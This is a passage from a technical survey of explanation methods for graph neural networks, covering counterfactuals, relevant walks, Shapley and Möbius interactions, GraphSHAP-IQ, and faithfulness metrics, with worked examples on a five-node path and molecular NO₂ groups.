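Some networks that identify who did what in a sentence multiply each message by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tested whether low gates mark unimportant messages. Dropping the messages with the lowest gates, 42% of the total, reduced performance by 16.1%, while GraphMask masked at least 84% of the messages in the same kind of network and reduced performance by less than 1%. The gates seem to adjust the scale of messages more than they select the important ones.

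### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a graph that changes the prediction. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) defines the task as finding a graph $G'$ that differs as little as possible from $G$ while $\Phi(G')\neq\Phi(G)$, where $\Phi$ is the trained network. Explainers usually search for $G'$ by minimising the sum of two losses, one that is lower when the prediction changes and one that increases with distance from the original graph.

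*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) did this by deleting edges alone. It found a counterfactual for most predictions on three standard datasets with planted motifs, removing fewer than 3 edges on average. At least 94% of the time, it chose edges known to be crucial.

Deletion can't explain every prediction. If a network classifies a molecule as harmless because it has no NO₂ group, removing bonds may never change the prediction, while adding the group would. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a recent shift towards methods that both add and delete edges. These methods can test many more changes, since most pairs of nodes in a typical graph have no edge between them.

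The main objection to counterfactuals is that the smallest change may exploit a weakness of the network. Attackers also look for small changes that alter a classifier's prediction, and *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses attack techniques to find counterfactuals. A change that exploits a weakness shows where the network is fragile, but it may not show what evidence the network normally relies on. For a molecule, the altered graph may also be chemically impossible.

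### Generating a typical graph for a class

Instead of explaining one prediction, an explainer can construct a graph that the network strongly assigns to a class. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program builds a graph one edge at a time. *PAGE* (2022) gives the reward for each step as a sum of three terms:

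1. The probability that the network assigns to the target class for the current graph.
2. The average result of completing the graph several times from this point.
3. A score for obeying rules written by experts, which for molecules could include how many bonds an atom can form.

*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a later method, GNNInterpreter, needs no such rules.

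Luo, Cheng and colleagues object that the generated graph may not be part of any real input. *Generative Explanations for Graph Neural Network* (Chen, Amara and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation of a class as a pattern that commonly appears in the graphs the network assigns to that class, so the generated graph might not count as one. The highest-scoring graph may be a strange one, such as a molecule with far more NO₂ groups than any real compound.

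The generator's choice between two graphs is also arbitrary when colour refinement can't distinguish them, as with the six-node ring and the two triangles. A single graph can't represent a class that the network recognises in several ways.

### Edge groups and message scale

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that scoring edges one at a time misses their joint effect. The paper measures the contribution of an edge or group of edges by how much the model's score drops when it is removed. In its example, an NO₂ group can contribute more than the sum of its edges. This happens when the edges can partly replace one another, so that removing either one alone has little effect.

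SeeExplainer, a method from Chen, Xia and colleagues, divides the graph into groups around its best-connected nodes and splits a group further if the pieces are denser. It then removes each group, and each edge between groups, and keeps those whose removal lowers the prediction score by more than the average for single edges. The researchers rated each explanation by the drop in prediction score when they removed it from the graph, minus the drop when they kept only the explanation. On this measure, SeeExplainer scored 87.7 for a GCN on Mutagenicity, compared with 57.7 for the next best method and 12.7 for GNNExplainer.

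The comparison may favor SeeExplainer because it chooses the size of its own explanations, while the researchers averaged the other methods' scores over several fixed sizes. The groups also come only from the graph's shape, so they may not match the combinations the network uses.

*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the soft mask itself. Multiplying messages by numbers below 1 shrinks them, and the effect compounds over layers. In a linear network where nodes pass on only what they receive from their neighbours, weights of 0.5 reduce messages to half their size in the first layer and an eighth in the third. The prediction may then change because the messages are unusually small rather than because they lack important information. This happened even when the researchers used the known correct explanation as the mask.

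Their alternative mixes each message $m$ with a random vector $\epsilon$ of the same length:

$$\tilde m=\sqrt{\rho}\,m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

The message is intact when $\rho$ is 1 and pure noise when $\rho$ is 0. Because $\epsilon$ points in a random direction, the average squared length is still $\rho\lVert m\rVert^2+(1-\rho)\lVert m\rVert^2=\lVert m\rVert^2$.

On a task of counting rings in molecules, masking everything outside the correct explanation reduced the network's support for its prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale, while adding noise instead reduced it by only 0.02. NICE, the full explainer built on this idea, ranked the correct edges better than nine other methods on all eight molecular datasets. Its lead was small on the mutagenicity data, at 87.1 against 85.6 for PGExplainer (a perfect ranking scores 100), and larger on ring counting, at 83.2 against 75.5 for the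 next best method. Noise corrects the size of the messages but not their direction, so the network still receives inputs unlike any it trained on.

### Two redundant motifs

Suppose a molecule contains two NO₂ groups and the network predicts "mutagenic" if at least one is present. Suppose also that each group has three edges and the network needs all three to recognise it. What should an explainer return?

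Either group is sufficient alone, and neither is necessary. The methods in this section give different results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Smallest subgraph that keeps the prediction | One complete group, chosen arbitrarily |
| Smallest deletion that changes the prediction | One edge from each group |
| Removing one edge at a time | A score of 0 for every edge |
| Shared masker, if the groups have identical node states | Both groups |

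GNNExplainer penalizes larger subgraphs, which favors keeping only one group when a second adds no benefit. If the network takes the maximum of two scores, one for each group, only the group with the larger score affects the output. Gradient descent then increases that group's weights while the penalty reduces the other's, so the random starting weights can determine which group remains. If the network adds the two scores, both groups have positive gradients and GNNExplainer may keep both. Such cases occur in real data, including the molecules with two interchangeable NO₂ groups that Xu and colleagues studied.

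A user who sees only one group might conclude that removing it would make the molecule harmless. The counterfactual shows that both groups must be removed. But it consists of two unconnected edges, and a chemist might not realise that each belongs to a larger group that matters as a whole. A gradient-based explainer may also have difficulty finding this counterfactual, because deleting the first edge brings no visible progress towards changing the prediction.

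SeeExplainer handles redundancy only within its groups of edges. If the two NO₂ groups fall into different edge groups, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so SeeExplainer discards both. PGExplainer and GraphMask do better when the NO₂ groups have identical node states, because a shared masker must then treat them alike, and dropping both would lose the prediction. Explainers based on Shapley values divide the credit between the two NO₂ groups.

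A deletion changes the prediction only if it breaks every sufficient subgraph, so here it must include an edge from each NO₂ group. This gives $3\times3=9$ smallest deletions, while there are only two smallest sufficient subgraphs. With ten such groups, there would be 59,049 smallest deletions and 10 smallest sufficient subgraphs. Listing the sufficient subgraphs as alternatives is therefore much shorter here, and it also shows the user that any one of them is enough.

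## Exact decompositions: walks and Shapley values

The explainers in the last section select part of a graph and discard the rest. We can also explain a prediction by dividing the output into parts that add up to it. We can divide it among the routes that information takes through the layers, or among the nodes that supply the information.

### Relevance along walks

In a network with $L$ layers, information reaches the output along walks of $L$ steps, each of which crosses an edge or stays at the same node. On the five-node path A–B–C–D–E, with features 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, C's output after two layers is 8, and we can divide it by working backwards. In the second layer, C adds its own value of 2 to B's value of 3 and D's value of 3. B's 3 consists of 1 from A, 0 from B itself and 2 from C. D's 3 divides in the same way, and C's own 2 came entirely from C. The result is:

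| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A–B–C | 1 |
| E–D–C | 1 |
| C–C–C | 2 |
| C–B–C | 2 |
| C–D–C | 2 |

Four other walks start at B or D and contribute nothing, because those nodes' features are 0. A method that scores only nodes would attribute 6 of the 8 to C. Scoring the walks also shows that 4 of those 6 come from walks that leave C and return through a neighbour.

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, extended this idea to trained networks. Their method, GNN-LRP, is based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. Suppose a walk passes from node $J$ to node $K$, and neuron $k$ of node $K$ has already received relevance $R_k$. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), neuron $j$ of node $J$ then receives

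$$R_j=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{I}\sum_{i\in I}\lambda_{IK}\,h_i\,\hat w_{ik}}\,R_k,\qquad \hat w=w+\gamma\max(0,w)$$

Here $h_j$ is the value of neuron $j$, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $J$ and $K$, and $w_{jk}$ is the trained weight between neurons $j$ and $k$. The fraction is neuron $j$'s share of the total neuron $k$ received from all nodes.

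The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the method emphasises positive contributions. Suppose a neuron receives 5 from one neighbour and −2 from another, so its value is 3. With $\gamma=0$, the neighbours' shares are 5 and −2. With $\gamma=1$, the positive contribution counts double, and the shares become 3.75 and −0.75. Both pairs add up to 3, so knowing the total is not enough to determine the shares. Schnake and colleagues prefer positive values of $\gamma$ because the shares become noisy in deep networks when $\gamma$ is 0.

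The relevances of all the walks add up exactly to the output if every layer is piecewise linear and has no constant terms (biases). Biases add amounts that come from no node, so they can leave part of the output unassigned.

To test GNN-LRP, Schnake and colleagues used its scores to decide which nodes to remove from a graph while changing the output as little as possible. Across seven trained models, no other method did better, although GNN-LRP often beat GNNExplainer only narrowly. In the reverse test, which added nodes to raise the output as quickly as possible, GNNExplainer did better on one model, a sentiment classifier for film reviews.

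The walks also exposed faults in that model, which counted the name "Hugh Grant" as evidence of a positive review and "Sandra Bullock" as evidence of a negative one. Averaging the walks' relevance over the whole dataset revealed a similar bias towards the word "lewis" without anyone having to read individual explanations.

### Finding the most relevant walks

The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. On a long path graph, $3^L$ walks stop at each node far from the ends after $L$ layers. That is 9 walks for two layers and about 3.5 billion for 20. The original GNN-LRP needed a separate pass through the network for every walk.

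We can compute the total relevance of the walks inside a subgraph without listing each walk. The relevance of a walk is a product with one factor per step, and walks that share steps share factors. Just as $ab+ac=a(b+c)$, we can add up the alternatives at each layer before multiplying by the next factor. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses this to compute the total in one backward pass, and the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of layers.

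Finding the individual walks with the highest relevance is harder. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) adapts an algorithm for finding the most probable sequence in a chain of random events. For each position in each layer, the algorithm stores only the most relevant route from there to the output. To find the second most relevant walk, it groups the remaining walks by where they first depart from the most relevant one, and searches each group.

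The search is exact for walks that specify one neuron at every step. Because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, a walk whose product is negative partway through can still end up with the highest relevance. The algorithm therefore ranks walks by absolute relevance and continues until it has found enough positive ones.

People usually want walks between nodes, though, and the relevance of such a walk is a sum over all the neurons it could pass through. The node-level search stores one route per node, the one that is best for the node's neurons taken together. It can miss the best walk, because the best route onward may differ between neurons in the same node. The search works well if relevance arriving at different neurons of a node spreads back to the previous layer in similar proportions. On four datasets, the average similarity of these proportions was above 0.8, where 1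 means identical. In tests on graphs small enough to check every walk, the search was generally accurate when $\gamma$ was at least 0.2 and inaccurate when $\gamma$ was 0.

In a larger test, Xiong and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people and trained a four-layer GNN to predict who would be infected after four steps. It was 82.5% accurate, close to the 83.1% achieved by a predictor that knew the rules of the simulation. The true chain of infection was among the top five walks 94.2% of the time. Finding the top walk took 0.14 seconds, while checking every walk would have taken more than 3,000 years. The test compared the walks with how the infection actually spread, but a network could predict infections accurately without following that chain.

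### Shapley values and Möbius interactions

Walks follow the network's internal steps. Shapley values, which come from game theory as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players, depend only on how the output changes when different combinations of inputs are present.

To apply them to a graph, we treat the nodes as players. For any set of nodes $T$, let $v(T)$ be the network's output when the nodes in $T$ keep their features and all the others have theirs replaced by fixed values, called the baseline. The edges stay in place. The Shapley value of node $i$ is its average effect on the output:

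$$\phi(i)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ nodes. The weights amount to adding the nodes one at a time in a random order and averaging over all orders. The values add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the actual output and the output when every node has baseline features. Shapley values are the only ones that have this property and three others: interchangeable players get equal values, players that never affect the output get zero, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each.

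A Shapley value combines what a node does alone with what it does jointly with others. Möbius interactions separate the two. The interaction of a set $S$ is the part of the output that appears only when all of $S$ is present and that no smaller group accounts for:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For two nodes, this is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\emptyset)$. Each node's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of every interaction it takes part in:

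$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}$$

Suppose a network outputs 1 only if two nodes are both present, and 0 otherwise. Neither node achieves anything alone, so their interaction is 1 and each gets a Shapley value of one half. Compare this with a network that needs only one of the two:

| Output is 1 if | Each node alone | Interaction of the pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| both nodes are present | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
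| at least one is present | 1 | −1 | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley values are identical, although both nodes are necessary in one case and either is sufficient in the other. The interaction between the nodes distinguishes the two cases, because it is positive when they work together and negative when they partly duplicate each other. A chemist studying a molecule with two NO₂ groups would need the interaction to know whether removing one group could change the prediction.

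### SubgraphX

Computing these values exactly normally requires the network's output for all $2^n$ sets of nodes, so earlier methods used approximations. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches for the connected subgraph with the highest Shapley value. It starts with the whole graph and removes nodes one at a time, using a tree search that concentrates on promising removals. It treats each candidate subgraph as a single player and each node outside it as a separate player.

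To save time, SubgraphX considers only players within $L$ hops of the candidate, where $L$ is the number of layers, and averages over 100 random sets of players instead of all possible sets. It sets the features of every other node to zero.

On molecules with an average of 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per explanation, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer. Without the $L$-hop limit it took 865 seconds, and without random sampling it took more than 10 hours. Removing SubgraphX's subgraphs lowered the predicted probability by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer's.

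The $L$-hop limit is itself an approximation when the prediction is about a whole graph, because two nodes up to $2L$ hops apart can lie in the same node's receptive field and so interact. The limit seems to have done little harm in this experiment, since the version without it scored 0.53.

### How locality makes exact values affordable

Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, showed that locality can make exact computation possible. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, relies on the fact that most Möbius interactions in a GNN are exactly zero. The argument has three steps:

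1. By locality, a node's final state stays the same when we replace the features of nodes outside its receptive field.
2. Suppose a set $S$ contains a node $u$ outside that receptive field. In the formula for $m(S)$, pair each set $T$ that lacks $u$ with the set $T\cup\{u\}$. The two give the same state but have opposite signs, so they cancel, and the interaction of $S$ in that node's state is zero.
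3. If the readout adds or averages the node states and the output layer is linear, the output is a weighted sum of these states plus a constant. Its interactions are the same weighted sum of the states' interactions. The interaction of $S$ is therefore zero unless some single receptive field contains all of $S$.

To find the remaining interactions, GraphSHAP-IQ runs the network once for each set of nodes that fits inside a receptive field. It needs no other runs, because every subset of such a set also fits. The number of runs is at most

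$$\sum_{i\in N}2^{|N_i|}$$

where $|N_i|$ is the size of node $i$'s receptive field. The cost is still exponential, but in the size of a receptive field and not in the size of the graph. For example, a two-layer network on a path of 30 nodes needs 432 runs instead of about a billion. (On the five-node path there is no saving, because C's receptive field is the whole graph.)

Real molecules have branches and rings, which make receptive fields larger. For one molecule with 30 atoms from the Mutagenicity dataset, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs, again instead of about a billion. The network had correctly predicted that the molecule was mutagenic. The nitrogen atoms contributed little to this prediction alone, and most of the contribution came from interactions within the NO₂ groups.

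Muschalik and colleagues estimated how much the method reduces the number of runs on eight chemical datasets, including these five:

| Dataset | Average number of nodes | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 21 | $10^4$ times fewer | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
| Mutagenicity | 30 | $10^5$ | $10^4$ | $10^2$ |
| BZR | 36 | $10^8$ | $10^6$ | $10^4$ |
| PROTEINS | 39 | $10^5$ | $10^3$ | $10^2$ |
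| COX2 | 41 | $10^9$ | $10^8$ | $10^6$ |

The saving depends heavily on how densely the nodes are connected. PROTEINS and COX2 have graphs of similar size, but COX2's are much sparser, and its saving is at least 10,000 times larger. Each added layer enlarges the receptive fields and reduces the saving.

The interactions can reveal structure that single-node scores would miss. In a molecule containing a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction was among the ring's six carbon atoms. This means the network responded to the six together in a way that no smaller group explained. The bonds stay in place throughout, so this tests only how the network uses the atoms' features, not how it uses the bonds.

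### Deep readouts and dense graphs

The third step of the argument fails if the readout is not linear. Suppose a readout sums the node states and outputs 1 if the total is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Two nodes at opposite ends of a large molecule, each contributing 1, would then have an interaction of 1 even though no receptive field contains both.

Muschalik and colleagues trained two GCNs on Mutagenicity, one with a linear readout and one with a two-layer neural network as its readout. The two were about equally accurate, but the second had interactions between atoms that shared no receptive field. Explanations limited to single atoms and pairs were similar for both networks.

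Designers can often choose a linear readout without losing accuracy, but an auditor has to work with the readout the network already has. GraphSHAP-IQ's guarantee would not cover Chemprop's default readout, for instance, which includes a neural network and so is not linear. Even with a linear readout, the guarantee applies only to a class's score before the network converts it to a probability, because that conversion is not linear.

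Dense graphs are the other obstacle. In a social network where everyone has 100 contacts, a single layer gives receptive fields of 101 people, each with $2^{101}$, or about $10^{30}$, subsets. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) found in *TN-SHAP-G* that the computation can be impractical for molecules and proteins too. A 36-atom molecule whose largest receptive field had 13 atoms took 13 seconds, while a 47-atom molecule with a receptive field of 17 took more than 15 minutes. On PROTEINS, GraphSHAP-IQ could handle fewer than 30% of the graphs.

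For larger receptive fields, GraphSHAP-IQ can ignore interactions above a chosen size, which makes its values approximate. Heidari and Rabusseau instead train a simpler model, a tensor network, to approximate the graph neural network's output on a sample of node sets. The tensor network consists of small tables of numbers, one per node, linked along the graph's edges. This structure lets them calculate the tensor network's Shapley values without trying every set.

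Those values are exact for the imitation and only approximate for the GNN. If the imitation's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every set of nodes, each Shapley value is off by at most $2\varepsilon$, but checking a sample of sets can't establish that the error stays within $\varepsilon$ on all of them. On Mutagenicity molecules with up to 20 atoms, the values were nearly proportional to the exact ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.993. A coarser version handled proteins with up to 600 nodes, where no exact values were available for comparison.

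### The choice of baseline

Even an exact Shapley value depends on how a node is removed. Yuan and colleagues set its features to zero, while Muschalik and colleagues use the average features over the graph. Another option is to delete the node and its edges. Heidari and Rabusseau describe such decisions as modelling choices that define the game.

We can calculate how much this matters on the five-node path, where C's output is $a+2b+3c+2d+e=8$ and the average feature is 0.8. If we delete C itself, we count its output as 0.

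| Treatment of a missing node | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set its feature to 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Set its feature to the average | 0.2 | −1.6 | 3.6 | −1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Delete it and its edges | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 8 |

All three rows are exact. B is irrelevant in the first row, lowers the output in the second, and raises it more than A does in the third. The second row adds up to 0.8 because it decomposes the difference between the output and 7.2, the output when every node has the average feature.

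The third row can be computed from the walks. In a network that only adds, deleting a node removes every walk that visits it, so the Möbius interaction of a group is the total relevance of the walks that visit all of its nodes and no others. The interaction of B and C is 2, from C–B–C, and that of A, B and C is 1, from A–B–C. B gets half of the first and a third of the second, for a total of 1.33. When missing nodes keep their edges, as in the first two rows, this network has no interactions between nodes.

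The baseline can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the features record each atom's element, a zero baseline describes an atom of no element, and an average describes one that is partly carbon and partly hydrogen. Muschalik and colleagues avoid deleting atoms because GNNs trained on whole molecules tend to perform poorly on the fragments that remain. A chemist could instead replace an atom with one of another element, such as oxygen with sulphur, but each choice of substitute would define a different game with its own Shapley values.

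## Faithfulness: testing whether an explanation is right

For a molecule with two NO₂ groups, the methods in the last two sections can return one group, both groups, or one bond from each. To choose between these answers, we need a way to test them. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network used to make its prediction, and plausible if it matches what a person expects. An explanation can be one without the other, because a network may predict mutagenicity from something no chemist would think of.

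Researchers usually divide faithfulness into sufficiency and necessity. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) define a strictly faithful explanation as one that is both strictly sufficient, meaning that no change to the rest of the graph alters the output, and strictly necessary, meaning that every change to the explanation alters it.

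Stability is a separate property. Some researchers call an explainer stable if it gives similar explanations for nearly identical graphs, and others call it stable if it gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same graph.

### Two fidelity scores

Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the network gives to its predicted class for the graph $G$. Let $R$ be the explanation, and $G\setminus R$ the graph that remains after deleting it. The two standard scores are

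$$\text{Fid}^-=|f(G)-f(R)|,\qquad \text{Fid}^+=|f(G)-f(G\setminus R)|$$

$\text{Fid}^-$ is low if the explanation alone is enough to reproduce the prediction, so it measures sufficiency. $\text{Fid}^+$ is high if the prediction depends on the explanation, so it measures necessity. (The terminology varies: *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* equates fidelity plus with sufficiency.)

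The formulas also work for other numerical outputs. On the five-node path A–B–C–D–E, the output at C after two layers is 8. If we delete edges but keep C itself, three possible explanations score as follows:

| Explanation | Output with only these edges | $\text{Fid}^-$ | Output without these edges | $\text{Fid}^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B–C and C–D | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A–B and D–E | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
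| All four edges | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The inner edges do better than the outer ones on both scores, but the whole graph does best. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that the full input is always faithful in this sense, so researchers often report the explanation's size too. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* leaves size out because rewarding small explanations can favour ones that omit something important.

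Redundancy also distorts the scores. If either of two NO₂ groups is enough for the prediction, an explanation containing only one of them has a $\text{Fid}^+$ near zero, even if the network responds to both.

### Altered graphs and the out-of-distribution problem

Suppose a network trained on whole molecules labels a 30-atom molecule mutagenic, and an explainer selects three bonds. To compute $\text{Fid}^-$, we run the network on the three-bond fragment alone. If the predicted probability of mutagenicity falls, the explanation may have missed something important, or the network may behave erratically on a graph so unlike its training data. This is called the out-of-distribution problem.

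*GInX-Eval* (2023) gives the example of a toxic molecule whose explanations lie closer to the non-toxic molecules in the network's internal representation. The paper also notes that deletion penalises explanations with disconnected pieces, because messages can't cross the gaps.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes robust fidelity, which keeps the altered graphs closer to the original. The robust version of $\text{Fid}^-$ deletes a random selection of the edges outside the explanation, rather than all of them, and averages the change in output over many selections. The robust version of $\text{Fid}^+$ does the same with the explanation's own edges. If each outer edge of the five-node path has a 10% chance of deletion, the inner edges have a robust $\text{Fid}^-$ of 0.2, compared with an ordinary $\text{Fid}^-$ of 2.

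Deleting a random fraction of the explanation's edges, rather than all of them, makes the test graphs less strange, but losing even a few bonds can break a molecule apart. The score also depends on the chosen deletion rate, and redundancy becomes harder to detect. Suppose an explanation contains two NO₂ groups, and the network keeps its prediction as long as at least one group has all three of its edges. Deleting the whole explanation always changes the prediction. If each edge has a 10% chance of deletion, both groups lose an edge only about 7% of the time, so a necessary explanation looks nearly irrelevant.

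Other tests replace parts of the graph instead of deleting them. RDT-Fidelity, a measure included in BAGEL, keeps the explanation's features, varies all the others, and averages the results. Azzolin and colleagues swap everything outside the explanation for the corresponding part of another graph in the dataset, and join the two pieces with random edges. The combined graph has a realistic size, though the random edges may not be realistic.

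Researchers can also remove the features that an explainer ranks highest and train a new network on what is left. *Zorro* (2021) lists this "remove and retrain" approach among the three main ways of testing explanations. Retraining makes the altered graphs familiar to the network, but the new network is not the one we wanted to explain. If it learns to predict the label from what is left, its accuracy will stay high even though the original network relied on the removed features.

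Deleting even one edge in a GCN stops the messages along that edge and also enlarges the messages along neighbouring edges. Researchers are still working on such problems. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026), for example, is about a version of fidelity that accounts for the type of intervention.

### Planted answers

We could test an explanation without altering the graph by planting the right answer in the data, as Ying and colleagues did when they attached house-shaped motifs to random graphs. But the motif is the right explanation only if the network used all of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) identifies common pitfalls in how researchers generate such artificial data, in the metrics they use and in how they present explanations.

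Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) list further pitfalls in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. Several patterns may each determine the label, an inaccurate network may have learned something else, and in some datasets randomly chosen edges score well as explanations. To avoid these problems, they built a dataset generator called ShapeGGen and included it in GraphXAI, a library for testing explainers.

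In its basic dataset, ShapeGGen builds about 1,200 small graphs, each around a house, and joins them into one network of more than 10,000 nodes. A node's label depends on whether its immediate neighbourhood touches one house or two. The generator records which nodes, edges and features count as the correct explanation. An explainer's accuracy is its overlap with that record:

$$\frac{\text{correctly selected}}{\text{correctly selected}+\text{wrongly selected}+\text{missed}}$$

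If a graph has several valid explanations, the explainer gets the score for the closest one.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers. SubgraphX had the best average accuracy and faithfulness across the artificial datasets. Across all eight explainers, unfaithfulness was about 60% lower when the motif was a triangle than when it was a house. For node features, the most faithful method beat random scores by only 0.001.

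The generator determines the data but not what a network learns from them. In the basic dataset, 4 of the 11 node features also correlate with the label, so a network could rely partly on those features and less on the houses. The recorded explanation also includes every house within three hops of the node, although the label depends only on houses that touch the node's immediate neighbourhood. A network could apply that rule perfectly without using the other houses.

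Some evidence suggests that planted answers are still useful for ranking explainers. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared scores based on planted answers with measures of sufficiency and necessity on three datasets, including BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, and found a strong correlation. But even when both kinds of score agree on which explainer is better, any particular explanation may still be wrong.

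### Metrics that disagree

Azzolin and colleagues showed that most faithfulness metrics have the same form. Each is the average change in output under random changes to the graph, drawn from an allowed set. The metrics differ in which changes they allow and in how they measure the output.

These choices can change whether an explanation passes or fails. A network might predict "mutagenic" if a molecule has an NO₂ group and lacks a second group that blocks its effect. If we test the NO₂ group by deleting the other atoms, it is perfectly sufficient, because deletion can't add a blocking group. If we replace those atoms with parts of other molecules, it fails whenever the new parts contain the blocking group. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for suitable networks and graphs, two metrics can disagree by as much as their scale allows.

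Azzolin and colleagues also used an artificial dataset to compare three networks that select their own explanations. With one set of allowed changes, LECI had a sufficiency of 81 and GSAT had 78. With a different set, GSAT led by 84 to 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal is weak evidence by itself. Using a different kind of test graph had a larger effect, moving the third network, CIGA, from last place with 65 to first with 85. The researchers conclude that anyone who certifies an explanation as faithful, such as a bank explaining a loan decision, must disclose how they tested it.

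Some popular metrics also don't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. In a one-layer network on the five-node path, B's output is 3, and only the edges A–B and B–C affect it. An explanation with just those edges has a $\text{Fid}^+$ of 3, and so does one with all four edges. Robust $\text{Fid}^+$ has the same flaw, because the chance of deleting a relevant edge doesn't depend on how many irrelevant ones the explanation contains.

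As a remedy, Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of the explanation's edges. If we delete one edge at random, the average change for B is 1.5 with the short explanation and 0.75 with the padded one. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust $\text{Fid}^+$ rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while their own measure fell from 54 to 34.

### When perfect faithfulness is uninformative

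Even with a good metric, the most faithful explanation may be useless. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for ordinary GNNs under four conditions:

1. The network is injective, which here means that any change to the features or edges in a node's receptive field changes the output.
2. The test can alter or delete parts of the graph but can't add new ones.
3. Any change in the predicted probabilities counts, however small.
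4. For node predictions, the network passes information only between neighbours.

If an explanation for a node leaves out part of the receptive field, then by the first condition altering that part changes the output, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. The whole receptive field is sufficient, because nothing outside it affects the output, and necessary, because every change inside it alters the output. An explanation that also included something from outside the field would not be strictly necessary, because that part could change without altering the output. The only strictly faithful explanation is therefore the receptive field itself or, for a graph prediction, the whole graph.

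That answer depends only on the graph and the number of layers, not on the weights. We could have found it before training, so we can't use it to find out what the network learned. The result also shows a conflict between two goals, because designers want a network to preserve all the information in a neighbourhood so that it can distinguish as many graphs as possible.

Real networks may not meet the first condition exactly. The additive network on the five-node path doesn't meet it. A's output is $2a+2b+c$, so raising $a$ by 1 and lowering $c$ by 2 leaves it unchanged. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether training can produce truly injective networks. But a network that is only roughly injective has much the same problem, because most changes to most inputs will still change the output slightly.

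The third condition is easier to give up, and the result doesn't apply to approximate faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be faithful enough and still much smaller than the receptive field. For C's output of 8, we can't leave out any edge if we allow no change, but we can leave out one outer edge if we tolerate a change of 1, and both if we tolerate a change of 2. How much we can leave out now depends on the network's weights, so the explanation is informative.

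Someone has to choose the tolerance, however, and different choices give different explanations. A natural choice is to ignore changes in probability unless they change the predicted class. The proof doesn't cover that case, though a borderline prediction would then need a larger explanation than a confident one. Networks that select a subgraph before making a prediction can also, in principle, avoid the result.

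### A benchmark of eight explainers

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, ran the largest recent comparison, in July 2026. They tested eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about 2 million explanations. The tasks used five datasets, each with one task about nodes and one about edges, and the networks were two-layer GCNs and attentional GNNs. There were no planted answers in the scoring. Besides running time, the researchers measured:

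- **Stability**, the similarity of two explanations from separate runs on the same input.
- **Effective compactness**, the number of top-ranked edges they had to remove, or features they had to replace, before the prediction changed. They stopped counting at 100.
- **Pertinence**, which compares the explainer's ranking with random rankings. It is the share of steps at which following the explainer's ranking has lowered the output further than following a random one.

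The table shows the averages for classifying edges:

| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Edge stability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Deconvolution | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.75 |
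| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Saliency | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
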